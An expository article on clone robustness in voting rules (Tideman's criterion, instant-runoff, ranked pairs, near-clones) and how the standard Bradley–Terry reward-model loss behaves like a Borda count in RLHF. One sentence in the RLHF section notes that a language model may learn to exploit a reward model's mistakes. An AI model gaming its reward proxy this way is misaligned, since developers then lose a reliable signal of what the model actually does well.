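# Clone robustness in preference aggregation and the reweighted Bradley–Terry loss

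## Background: from pairwise comparisons to a single ranking

A method for combining many people's preferences into one result is clone-robust if adding a near-copy of an existing option changes the result little or not at all. Voting theorists have studied a version of this property, called independence of clones, since 1987, because under some voting rules a second, almost identical candidate can change who wins. The same question has since come up in machine learning, where developers of language models collect many human judgements about which of two responses is better. They usually turn those judgements into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the usual way of fitting the scores is not clone-robust, and proposed a reweighted version that is.

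### Voting rules

A voting rule is a function that takes a ballot from each voter and returns a group decision. Here, a ballot is a ranking of the candidates from best to worst, and the decision can be one winner, several tied winners, or a ranking of all the candidates. Voting theorists often write "alternative" instead of "candidate", because the options may be budgets rather than politicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen who disagreed about how to count ballots, with pioneering the field.

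The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the disagreement with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality, the most common rule in everyday use, counts only first places. A has 8 first places, B has 7, C has 6 and D has none, so A wins, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last.

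Majority comparison takes the candidates two at a time and finds which one is ranked higher by more voters. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Condorcet held that a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head should win, which here means C.

With *m* candidates, the Borda count awards *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last place. B wins with 3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. So A, B or C can win on the same ballots, depending on the rule.

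The Borda score can also be computed by adding up a candidate's votes across all head-to-head contests, since a ballot gives the candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. This method is more useful for what follows. B gets 13 votes against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, which again makes 44. Dividing by the 63 votes available (21 voters times three opponents) gives B's average win rate, about 0.70, which is the probability that a randomly drawn voter ranks B above a randomly drawn opponent.

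An average over opponents depends on which opponents are included. Nearly half of B's points come from D, whom every voter ranks below B. If D is removed from the ballots, C wins the Borda count with 24 points to B's 23, even though no voter has changed their mind about B and C. Borda would reply that B's unanimous win over D is real information about B, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument between his followers and Condorcet's as unsettled.

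Majority comparison is immune to this particular trouble, since C beats B by 11 to 10 whether or not D is standing. It has a different one. Take three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks A, then B, then C.
- Voter 2 ranks B, then C, then A.
- Voter 3 ranks C, then A, then B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter is perfectly consistent, but the majority goes round in a circle, and no candidate beats both of the others. This is a majority cycle. (The Borda count gives all three candidates 3 points and declares a tie.)

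### The Bradley–Terry model

Ranking a long list is hard work. Picking the better of two options is much easier, and so a lot of preference data consists of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns such data into scores. It assigns each alternative *x* a number *r*(*x*) and makes the chance that someone prefers *x* to *y* depend only on the difference between their numbers:

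$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)]. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses the same form, with algorithms as the players and data sets as the matches.

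In practice the comparisons are known, and the scores are estimated from them by minimising a loss. Each comparison contributes −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), which is small if the scores make the observed outcome likely and large if they make it unlikely. The fitted scores minimise the sum of these terms, which is the negative log-likelihood of the data. This sum counts every comparison equally and is called the standard Bradley–Terry loss, or standard loss for short.

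With two alternatives the fit takes a few lines. Suppose *x* wins 75 of 100 comparisons with *y*, and write *d* for the gap *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*). The loss is

$$L(d) = -75 \ln \sigma(d) - 25 \ln\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope works out to 100σ(*d*) − 75. The slope is zero when σ(*d*) = 0.75, so the best gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The fitted model then predicts exactly the win rate in the data.

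With three or more alternatives, an exact match may not exist. In the majority cycle above, each candidate beats the next with two thirds of the vote. No three scores can reproduce this, because each candidate would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first. The standard loss is lowest when all three have the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. More generally, when every pair is compared equally often and each alternative has its own free score, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by average win rate, which is Borda's order.

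Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the example above, and so do 0.55 and −0.55, or 101.10 and 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score from a reward model therefore carries no information on its own. A score of 4.2 doesn't show whether a response is good or bad unless there is another score to compare it with.

The other point concerns unanimity. If *x* wins all 100 comparisons, the loss is −100 ln σ(*d*), which keeps falling as *d* grows and never reaches a minimum. The fitted gap runs off to infinity. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on large scores,

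$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{x} r(x)^2$$

where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. Procaccia and colleagues include this term to guarantee that a solution exists, and it also makes the solution unique, since adding 100 to every score is no longer free. The price is some shrinkage. Take λ = 0.1 and write the loss in win rates instead of counts (0.75 and 0.25 in place of 75 and 25). The gap for a 75% win rate then falls from 1.10 to about 0.88, with the two scores at plus and minus 0.44. The unanimous case gets a finite gap of about 2.13.

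### How language models learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought the Bradley–Terry model into the training of language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, which is a function that scores responses. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

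The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 prompts. The labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

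Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and sees RLHF's main contribution in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify. But developers who fit reward models still use Bradley–Terry by default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the basis of the most common reward-model objective, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes it in the standard recipe, noting that the labels may come from a prompted language model as well as from people.

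A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The network can score responses that nobody has compared with anything, which a table of fitted scores could not do. But the scores can no longer vary independently, because changing the network to raise one response's score shifts others too. Much of the theory sets this complication aside and treats each alternative's score as independent.

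The last step has a brake on it. For a given prompt, the language model's training objective is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here π is the probability distribution over responses that the model is learning, π<sub>base</sub> is the distribution it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Without the KL penalty, the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, since the reward is, as Lambert notes, at best a proxy for the real objective. A larger β makes the penalty weaker.

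If training reached the exact optimum, each response's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power β*r*(*y*). If two responses started out equally likely and their scores differed by ln 3, the higher-scoring one would become three times as likely as the other at β = 1, nine times at β = 2 and 243 times at β = 5. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an aggregation error that looks small in the scores can become large in the model's behaviour.

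### The voters and the alternatives

This setup corresponds fairly directly to voting. The annotators are the voters, the items they compare are the alternatives, and the fitting procedure is the voting rule, except that it outputs a set of scores instead of a winner.

The analogy isn't perfect, since an annotator sees only a handful of pairs, while a voter ranks the whole field. People also tend to think about the two differently. Statisticians usually read the Bradley–Terry model as a way to recover one true set of scores from noisy judgements. But *x* can beat *y* 75% of the time because every annotator leans mildly towards *x*, or because three quarters of them always choose *x* and the rest always choose *y*. The standard loss gives a score gap of ln 3 in both cases. A divided population has no single true set of scores to recover, so fitting the model settles a disagreement between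 annotators, even if nobody intended it to.

Procaccia and colleagues list three ways to define an alternative. It can be a single response to a fixed prompt, which is the simplest case. It can be a question together with its answer, since real datasets cover many questions, though annotators then only compare pairs that share a question. Or it can be the language model that wrote the response, in which case the fitted scores rank models. The choice affects how much data there is per alternative, since a freshly generated response often appears in only one comparison, while a model can appear in many.

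Identifying near-copies also requires a measure of how close two texts are, which usually comes from an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, which makes each text a point in a space with many dimensions. The straight-line distance between two points represents how much the texts differ in the features the network has picked up. Replacing an adjective with a synonym should barely move the point. Procaccia and colleagues also assume that an annotator's scores for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This assumption is as much about the embedding as about the annotators, and it would fail if, say, inserting the word "not" reversed what a response recommends while hardly moving its embedding.

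Near-copies are common in this kind of data because a language model sampled many times on one prompt tends to repeat a few substantive answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of each answer in the dataset reflects the sampling and filtering as much as people's preferences. If six of ten responses are rewordings of the same answer, every response's average win rate is mostly its win rate against that answer. With a different batch of samples, it could have been mostly a win rate against another answer.

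Borda could defend counting B's large win over D because D was a separate candidate, so the voters' opinion of D added information. But a seventh rewording of an answer that annotators have already judged six times adds almost no information. The number of copies of an option in the data is arbitrary, yet it can decide the ranking. More annotators would not fix this, since it happens even when the dataset records the population's exact win rate for every pair.

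## 1987 to 2025: duplicate candidates in voting theory

In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Nicolaus Tideman (1987) recounts being nominated for class treasurer when he was 12. A girl named Michelle was also running, so he made a quick calculation and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

The trick worked because plurality voting counts only first choices. Suppose everyone who voted for Michelle or Charlotte ranked the other second. Without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would then have won 23 to 13. Tideman later turned the episode into a criterion for judging voting rules.

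### The criterion

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between two of them or tied with one of them. The group must have at least two members and can't include every candidate. Michelle and Charlotte are clones because 23 voters ranked them in the top two places and the other 13 ranked both below Tideman.

Clones need not be equally popular. If all 36 children preferred Charlotte to Michelle, the two would still be clones, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. In *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) motivate the definition by imagining that voters see each candidate as a point in a space of attributes. If two candidates occupy the same point, nobody will rank a third between them. But clones aren't necessarily similar, since a handful of voters can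 rank two very different candidates next to each other by chance. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) simulated elections in which five voters ranked four candidates at random, and 17.3% of the elections contained a pair of clones.

A voting rule is independent of clones if two things hold whenever one clone leaves the ballot:

- Some member of the clone set wins afterwards if and only if some member won before.
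- A candidate outside the set wins afterwards if and only if that same candidate won before.

So adding or removing a clone may change which clone wins, but it must not change whether a clone wins or which candidate outside the group wins.

### Splitting votes and piling up points

Under plurality voting, clones hurt each other by splitting their supporters' votes. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. If a clone of A enters and A's 60 supporters split evenly between the two, each gets 30 votes. B then wins with 40, although 60 of the 100 voters rank B last.

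Oregon's election for governor in 1934 looked much like this. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, give the result: 116,677 votes for the Democrat, Charles Martin, 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. The two Republicans took about three votes in five between them, and both lost. (The voters marked one name each, so whether Zimmerman and Dunne were clones in the strict sense is anyone's guess.)

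The Borda count has the opposite fault. Three voters rank A over B and two rank B over A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. B's supporters then nominate B′, whom every voter ranks just below B:

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, B′ | 2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| 2 | B, B′, A | 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although voters still prefer A to B by 3 to 2. Adding B′ gives B an extra point on all five ballots, but gives A an extra point only on the three that rank A above B.

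Larger majorities fall in the same way to more clones. Let *p* be the share of voters who prefer A, and let *k* clones stand directly below B on every ballot. A's points per voter are *p*(*k* + 1), and B's are *pk* + (1 − *p*)(*k* + 1). B is ahead when

$$k + 1 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

One clone overturns a 60% majority, and nine overturn a 90% majority.

This calculation depends on everyone ranking the clones *below* B. If B′ is a true duplicate, voters should be as likely to rank it above B as below. B then wins 40% of the time against A and 50% against B′, for an average of 45%, while A's average stays at 60%. B's average stays below 50% no matter how many such duplicates enter. Evenly matched duplicates therefore can't change the Borda winner when the original race has only A and B, but they can when it has three distinct candidates, as the next example will show. The three-candidate case is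 more relevant to a dataset full of paraphrases.

Strategic nomination is entering a candidate to change how the others fare. Under plurality, a faction wants its opponents to have clones, as Tideman realized when he was young, while under Borda it wants to run as many clones of its own candidate as it can. Berker and colleagues call plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive". Tideman considered this sensitivity to clones quite serious for both rules.

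### Why not demand more?

It may seem odd to single out clones. If a candidate loses, why should their presence matter at all?

One requirement of this broader kind is Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's preference between two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. For rules that choose a single winner, the corresponding requirement, which Delemazure calls independence of losers, is that removing a losing candidate must not change the winner. No rule that follows the majority when only two candidates stand can always meet this requirement, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In the earlier cycle of three voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. If A wins, removing B makes C the winner. If B wins, removing C makes A the winner, and if C wins, removing A makes B the winner.

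Zavist and Tideman present independence of clones as a weakening of this kind of consistency that practical rules can meet. It restricts the requirement to candidates whom no voter separates. The cycle above contains no clones, so the criterion imposes no constraint there. Unlike independence of losers, it also applies when the winner leaves. If one of the winner's clones remains, a clone must win.

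### One election, seven rules

Tideman tested 13 existing rules. Several of them fail on a single election with 48 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 9 | V, W, X, Y, Z |
| 8 | W, V, X, Z, Y |
| 15 | X, Z, Y, W, V |
| 16 | Y, Z, V, W, X |

V and W are clones, and so are Y and Z. The two pairs and X form a majority cycle. V and W each beat X by 33 to 15, X beats both Y and Z by 32 to 16, and Y and Z each beat both V and W by 31 to 17. Within the pairs, V beats W and Y beats Z, each by 25 to 23.

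Now let W withdraw.

| Rule | Winner with all five | Winner without W |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Y | V |
| Borda | Y | X |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | Y | X and Y tie |
| Kemeny (best-fitting whole ranking) | Y | X |
| Instant-runoff | Y | Y |
| Ranked pairs | V | V |
| Schulze | V and W tie | V |

The first four rules fail. Plurality fails because V and W split the vote. V has 9 first places and W has 8, so both lose to Y, which has 16, but V would have 17 and beat Y if W were not running.

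The Borda result is more surprising, because removing W changes the winner from Y to X, and neither is a clone of W. With W on the ballot, Y has 103 points and X has 94, but W supplies 31 of Y's points and only 15 of X's. Without W, X leads by 79 to 72. W and V are nearly level with each other, so the change does not depend on a weak decoy. W matters because it is a second opponent of a type that Y beats and X loses to. Copeland fails similarly, because it counts Y's victories over V and W as two separate wins.

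Kemeny's rule takes a longer route to the same trouble. It gives every possible ranking a score, adding the margin of each head-to-head result that the ranking respects and subtracting the margin of each one that it contradicts. The winner is the candidate at the top of the best ranking. In a cycle, every ranking has to contradict something, and the best one contradicts whatever is cheapest. With all five candidates standing, the costs are:

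- Y and Z over V and W: four contests with a margin of 14, so 56.
- V and W over X: two contests with a margin of 18, so 36.
- X over Y and Z: two contests with a margin of 16, so 32.

Contradicting X's two victories carries the smallest penalty, and that puts Y on top. Without W, the penalties are 28, 18 and 32, so the best ranking contradicts V's victory over X, and X wins. Removing Z as well changes them to 14, 18 and 16, so the best ranking contradicts Y's victory over V, and V wins. Any side of the cycle can therefore win, depending on the number of clones, even though the 48 voters' opinions stay the same.

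Some rules, such as minimax, fail in subtler ways. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Adding one clone of a candidate is harmless, since at least one of the two doesn't lose to the other and so keeps the original's worst defeat. But three clones can beat each other in a circle, which can give each of them a larger worst defeat. In another of Tideman's elections, the clones W, X and Y each beat Z by 3 votes, but W beats X by 9, X beats Y by 13 and Y beats W by 5. Z has the smallest worst defeat, so Z wins despite losing to every other candidate. If W withdraws, X wins.

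Of the 13 rules, only the alternative vote (which Americans call instant-runoff voting) and Thomas Schwartz's GOCHA rule passed. GOCHA treats every cycle at the top as a tie.

### Why instant-runoff passes

In each round of instant-runoff voting, every ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If no candidate has a majority, the one with the fewest votes drops out and another round begins. The single transferable vote (STV) is the same procedure when there is one seat to fill.

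Compare an election that includes several clones with one that includes just a single member of the group. Leaving ties aside, the argument goes like this:

1. When a clone goes out, every ballot it held moves to another clone, if any is left, because no voter ranks an outsider in between. The group's total stays the same.
2. While at least one clone remains, the outsiders' votes don't depend on how many there are. A ballot that ranks the group above the remaining outsiders counts for the group, whichever clone it happens to name first.
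3. Suppose an outsider goes out while several clones remain. That outsider had fewer votes than each clone, and so fewer than all the clones put together. It would have gone out at the same stage against a single clone holding the group's whole total.
4. Eventually one clone is left. At that point the count is exactly what it would have been if only that clone had stood.

From then on, the two elections are identical. In the 48-voter example, W is eliminated early and its 8 ballots go to V, which then has 17, as it would if W had never entered. X is eliminated next with 15, its ballots go to Y, and Y beats V 31 to 17.

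The argument depends on transfers following first places. The Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most *last* places, fails on the same election. Y wins if Z runs, but if Z withdraws, Y is eliminated first because it inherits nine last places from Z. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer later proved that, among runoff rules that eliminate candidates by their scores, only STV satisfies an independence-of-clones property.

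Tideman still wasn't satisfied with instant-runoff. It can eliminate a candidate who would beat every rival head to head, and moving a winner up someone's ballot can make that winner lose. He wanted a rule that resisted clones but didn't have these faults.

### Ranked pairs, and the trouble with ties

Tideman's solution to the problem of duplicate candidates was ranked pairs. This method sorts all the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, then accepts each one in that order unless it would contradict the results already accepted. The accepted results give a ranking, and the candidate at the top wins.

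In the 48-voter election, the rule first accepts the victories of V and W over X, which have margins of 18, and then X's victories over Y and Z, which have margins of 16. It skips the victories of Y and Z over V and W, which have margins of 14, because they would complete a cycle. It then accepts the narrow results within each group, and V wins. Removing W deletes its entries from the list and leaves the others unchanged. This is roughly why the rule works: all the clones in a group have the same margin against any given outsider, so extra copies repeat entries without making any of them larger. Kemeny's rule adds the repeated entries together, so clones can change its result.

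The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed more recently, uses the same fact. It is based on chains of victories, such as V over X over Y, and a chain's strength is its smallest margin. V beats Y if the strongest chain from V to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to V. In the example, their strengths are 16 and 14. A chain that passes through two clones could pass through just one of them with the same margins on the way in and out, so adding clones doesn't strengthen any chain between outsiders. Schulze proved that his method is independent of clones, and Berker and colleagues report that the Spanish town of Silla uses it for referendums.

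Tideman's 1987 proof that ranked pairs is independent of clones assumed that no pairwise contest is tied and that no two margins are equal, except where clones force them to be. He looked for a counterexample among the remaining cases, didn't find one, and invited others to try. Zavist and Tideman found one two years later, with nine voters and seven candidates. Ten of its contests have a margin of 3, so the winner can depend on the order in which the rule considers them. One candidate can win under some order when a particular clone of another candidate is present, but under no order when that clone is absent.

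Their repair uses the ballot of one voter to settle the order. That voter ranks the clones together like everyone else, and so the tie-breaking never pushes an outsider in between them. With this addition ranked pairs is completely independent of clones. The price, as Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's *Split Cycle* (2020) points out, is anonymity, because the result can now depend on whose ballot breaks the ties. (Their own rule, also called Split Cycle, satisfies the criterion too.)

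Clones can also change the odds when a tie is broken by drawing lots. If A and B tie and the organisers toss a coin, B has a one in two chance of winning. If B has a clone who also ties and the organisers draw one of the three names, the chance that B or the clone wins is two in three. Tideman's solution was to draw a voter at random instead and elect the tied candidate that voter ranks highest.

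### Which clone should win?

One question the criterion leaves open is how hard it is to exploit a rule that fails it. From 2010, Edith Elkind, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko studied the computational difficulty of manipulating elections by adding or deleting clones. Manipulation is difficult partly because the manipulator controls how many clones enter but the voters decide how to order them, and the Borda examples above show how much that order matters.

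Clone sets can contain smaller ones. Two candidates from one wing of a party may be clones, for example, while the party's whole slate forms a larger clone set. In 2012, Elkind and the same two colleagues used a data structure called a PQ-tree to represent all the clone sets of an election. Delemazure notes that Berker and others have since used it to define the distance between two candidates as the size of the smallest clone set that contains both. In the 48-voter election, V and W are at distance 2, while V and X are at distance 5 because the only clone set containing both is the set of all five candidates.

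The criterion also leaves open which clone should win, and instant-runoff can produce a strange result. If all 13 of Tideman's supporters in the school election had preferred Charlotte to Michelle, instant-runoff would have eliminated Charlotte, who had the fewest first places, and Michelle would then have beaten Tideman by 23 to 13. A clone would have won, as the criterion requires, but 24 of the 36 children would have preferred Charlotte to Michelle.

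Composition consistency, a stricter axiom that Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier studied in 1996, rules this out. If the clone group would win as a single candidate, the voting rule must elect the clone who wins when the same rule is applied to the clones alone. Here that clone is Charlotte, so instant-runoff fails this axiom. Ranked pairs elects her because it first accepts her victory over Michelle, by a margin of 12, and then both girls' victories over Tideman, by margins of 10.

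Zavist and Tideman's proof splits the final ranking into a ranking of the clones among themselves and a ranking of the field with the clones treated as a single entry. Ranked pairs could have produced each of these separately. The extra protection matters most to the clones. Under instant-runoff, a faction can run two candidates without losing the office to an outsider, but the more popular of the two may still lose to the other.

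Berker and colleagues raised a more practical worry in 2022, that proving a rule resists clones is of little use if candidates drop out anyway. A candidate who doesn't believe the rule resists clones may drop out to avoid splitting the vote, and one who does believe it may still drop out for fear that supporters will blame them for a defeat. Berker and colleagues therefore asked for which rules clone resistance is easy to see, borrowing from Shengwu Li's work on auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is optimal, but seeing this takes some reasoning. In the equivalent rising-price auction, it is obvious that a bidder should stay in until the price passes what the item is worth to them.

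"Obvious Independence of Clones" models an observer who sees every step of the count and can take notes, but can do only a fixed, small amount of computation. A rule is *obviously* independent of clones if its count can proceed in rounds that such an observer could follow and check. STV and ranked pairs meet this definition. The Schulze method is independent of clones but doesn't meet it, because finding its winner requires a table of the strongest chains between all pairs of candidates. These results concern a formal observer and don't show whether actual voters find ranked pairs easier to trust than the Schulze method.

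### When clones are only nearly adjacent

All of these guarantees apply only to perfect clones, and a single voter with unusual tastes can make two candidates imperfect clones. Tideman recognized part of this problem in 1987, when he considered a simple fix that could be added to any voting rule. It would search the ballots for clones, hold a contest within each set, remove the losers and then count as usual. He rejected it because one changed ballot could break up a clone set and switch the election from one procedure to the other. He described the resulting boundaries between winners as having "ragged edges".

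Delemazure asks whether the better rules escape this. He uses two measures of how far a pair of candidates is from being clones. The first, α, is the share of voters who don't rank the pair next to each other. The second, β, is the average number of other candidates standing between them. Suppose nine of ten voters rank two candidates together, and the tenth puts 98 others in between. Then α is only 0.1, but β is 9.8. Perfect clones have zero on both. (Procaccia and colleagues' approximate clones are a different thing: they lie close together in a feature space, whatever the ballots look like.)

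A ballot with *m* candidates has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, of which *m* − 1 are adjacent. The average α over all pairs is therefore always (*m* − 2)/*m*, which is 0.5 with four candidates and 0.8 with ten.

The theoretical results are mostly bad news. Here is a version of his first counterexample with 1,001 voters:

- 500 voters rank A, then B, then C.
- 500 voters rank C, then B, then A.
- One voter ranks A, then C, then B.

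B and C are perfect clones, and A and B are clones for everyone except the last voter. Suppose the criterion applies to both pairs. If A wins and is then removed, the win should pass to B, but C beats B by 501 to 500. If B wins and is removed, the win should pass to C, but A beats C by 501 to 500. If C wins and is removed, the win should pass to B, but A beats B by the same margin. The criterion is therefore violated whichever candidate wins. Enlarging the electorate brings α as close to zero as one likes, so no rule that agrees with the majority between two candidates can be independent of approximate clones at any tolerance above zero.

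Perhaps that is too much to ask. A weaker version requires only that *at least one* of the two near-clones can leave without changing the outcome, where a win for either counts as the same outcome. Instant-runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all fail this as well once there are four candidates, again at any tolerance. For instant-runoff, Delemazure's construction with 405 voters looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
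|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C, D |
| 100 | B, A, C, D |
| 100 | D, A, B, C |
| 101 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

Only the last four voters, about 1%, rank another candidate between A and B. When all four candidates run, D has 100 first-place votes, C has 101, and A and B have 102 each. D is eliminated first, then C, and A wins. If B withdraws, D gains the two voters in the bottom row and has 102, so C is eliminated first instead. C's ballots go to D, and D beats A by 203 to 202. If A withdraws instead, D beats B by 203 to 202. So one of A and B wins only if both run.

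The guarantees that survive in theory depend on how cyclic the majority preferences are. If some candidate beats every other head to head, any rule that always elects such a candidate passes the weaker test, because at least one of the two near-clones must be a loser, and removing a loser leaves the winner's victories intact. Ranked pairs and Schulze also pass, however far apart the near-clones are, if no head-to-head contest is tied and the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it has at most three members. Delemazure cites evidence that most large elections have a candidate who beats all the others, and that the exceptions usually involve a group of no more than three. With exactly three candidates and a single winner, instant-runoff also passes if no more than a third of the voters separate the near-clones in their rankings.

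### Near-clones in real ballots

Delemazure then analyzed real ballots. The largest elections in his data are 1,070 profiles from Scottish local elections, in which parties often run several candidates. None of them contains perfect clones, even after he discarded every ballot that didn't rank every candidate, but near-clones are common. Of the candidate pairs that at most 20% of voters separate, 99.4% belong to the same party.

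Another dataset, closer to the subject of reward models, comes from experiments in which a language model wrote group statements on topics such as climate change, and five participants ranked four of them. The statements for each group draw on the same set of opinions and often resemble each other. Of 2,581 profiles, 36.5% contain perfect clones, about twice the rate for random rankings.

He removed candidates from these profiles and recorded how often each rule met the original, stricter criterion. "Near-clones" here are pairs that some voters separate, but no more than 20%.

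| Rule | Statements: perfect clones | Statements: near-clones | Statements: all pairs | Scotland: near-clones | Scotland: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% | 62% | 94% | 76% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% | 94% | 78% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 54% | 84% | 72% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 48% | 84% | 66% |

These results are much more encouraging than the theorems. The closer two candidates are to being clones, the more often the outcome stays the same. With near-clones, the rules that resist perfect clones preserve the outcome more often than Borda and plurality, by at least ten percentage points. The constructions with 1,001 and 405 voters need almost tied contests, which most elections don't have. A third dataset, from figure skating, usually had a clear winner, and all four rules met the criterion for every near-clone pair.

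The 85% figure for the statements may understate how well instant-runoff would do with a larger panel. With only five voters, a near-clone pair is one that exactly one voter separates, and that voter is a fifth of the electorate. The Scottish figure of 94% probably gives a better idea, though it comes from the minority of conditions in which voters chose to rank every candidate.

Delemazure concludes that the weaker criterion may be too weak to mean much in practice. Every rule met it for more than 90% of all pairs in each of the three datasets. Among the statements, instant-runoff broke it for 5% of the pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3% of the pairs that all five separated. Pairs that far apart often consist of a favourite and a statement that nearly everyone disliked, and removing the disliked one rarely changes the result.

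It is still an open problem whether any sensible rule can satisfy even that for four or more candidates, at some tolerance above zero. Part of the difficulty is that an election has to name a winner, so even a slight change that takes D from 202 votes to 203 changes who wins. Delemazure suggests looking at rules that give each candidate a *probability* of winning, and requiring only that removing a near-clone changes the probabilities by an amount that depends on α. A reward model's scores can also move by small amounts, and Procaccia and colleagues' definition for reward learning uses this.

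## 1929 to 2024: the Bradley–Terry loss is recognised as a Borda count

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players from tournament results. He gave each player a strength, made the chance of winning depend on the two players' strengths as in the Bradley–Terry model, and chose the strengths that made the actual results most likely. With these strengths, the sum of a player's predicted chances of winning over all their games equals the number of games they won.

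This property is the reason reward models share the Borda count's weakness to clones. Halpern and colleagues trace its long and fragmented history. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the property independently in 1952, Ford also rediscovered it independently, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed the results came from players with fixed strengths, so they treated the property as a fact about estimating those strengths. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues connected Zermelo's ranking to Borda's in 2009.

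Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF. They studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that a reward model fitted to a mixed group of annotators ranks the alternatives by Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the average win rate

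Suppose there are *m* alternatives, every pair is compared equally often, and *p*(*x* ≻ *y*) is the share of the population that prefers *x* to *y*. The standard loss is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} p(x \succ y)\, \ln \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

The sum includes each pair twice, once for each possible winner. As in the earlier fit with two alternatives, the slope of a pair's loss is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. Raising *r*(*x*) widens the gap between *x* and every opponent by the same amount, so the slopes add up:

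$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x)} = \sum_{y \neq x} \Big[\sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) - p(x \succ y)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every *x*, which gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} p(x \succ y)$$

This is Zermelo's property. The left side is the total that the fitted scores predict for *x*, and the right side is the total in the data. Dividing both by *m* − 1 gives average win rates.

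It remains to show that a higher average win rate means a higher score. There is a small obstacle, which is that no two alternatives face quite the same opponents, because *x* never faces itself. To get round this, add ½ to both sides for an imaginary contest between *x* and itself. The left side is now *f*(*r*(*x*)), where

$$f(t) = \sum_{\text{all } y} \sigma\big(t - r(y)\big)$$

The function *f* is the same for every alternative and increases with *t*, so *x* has a higher score than *y* exactly when *x* has a higher average win rate.

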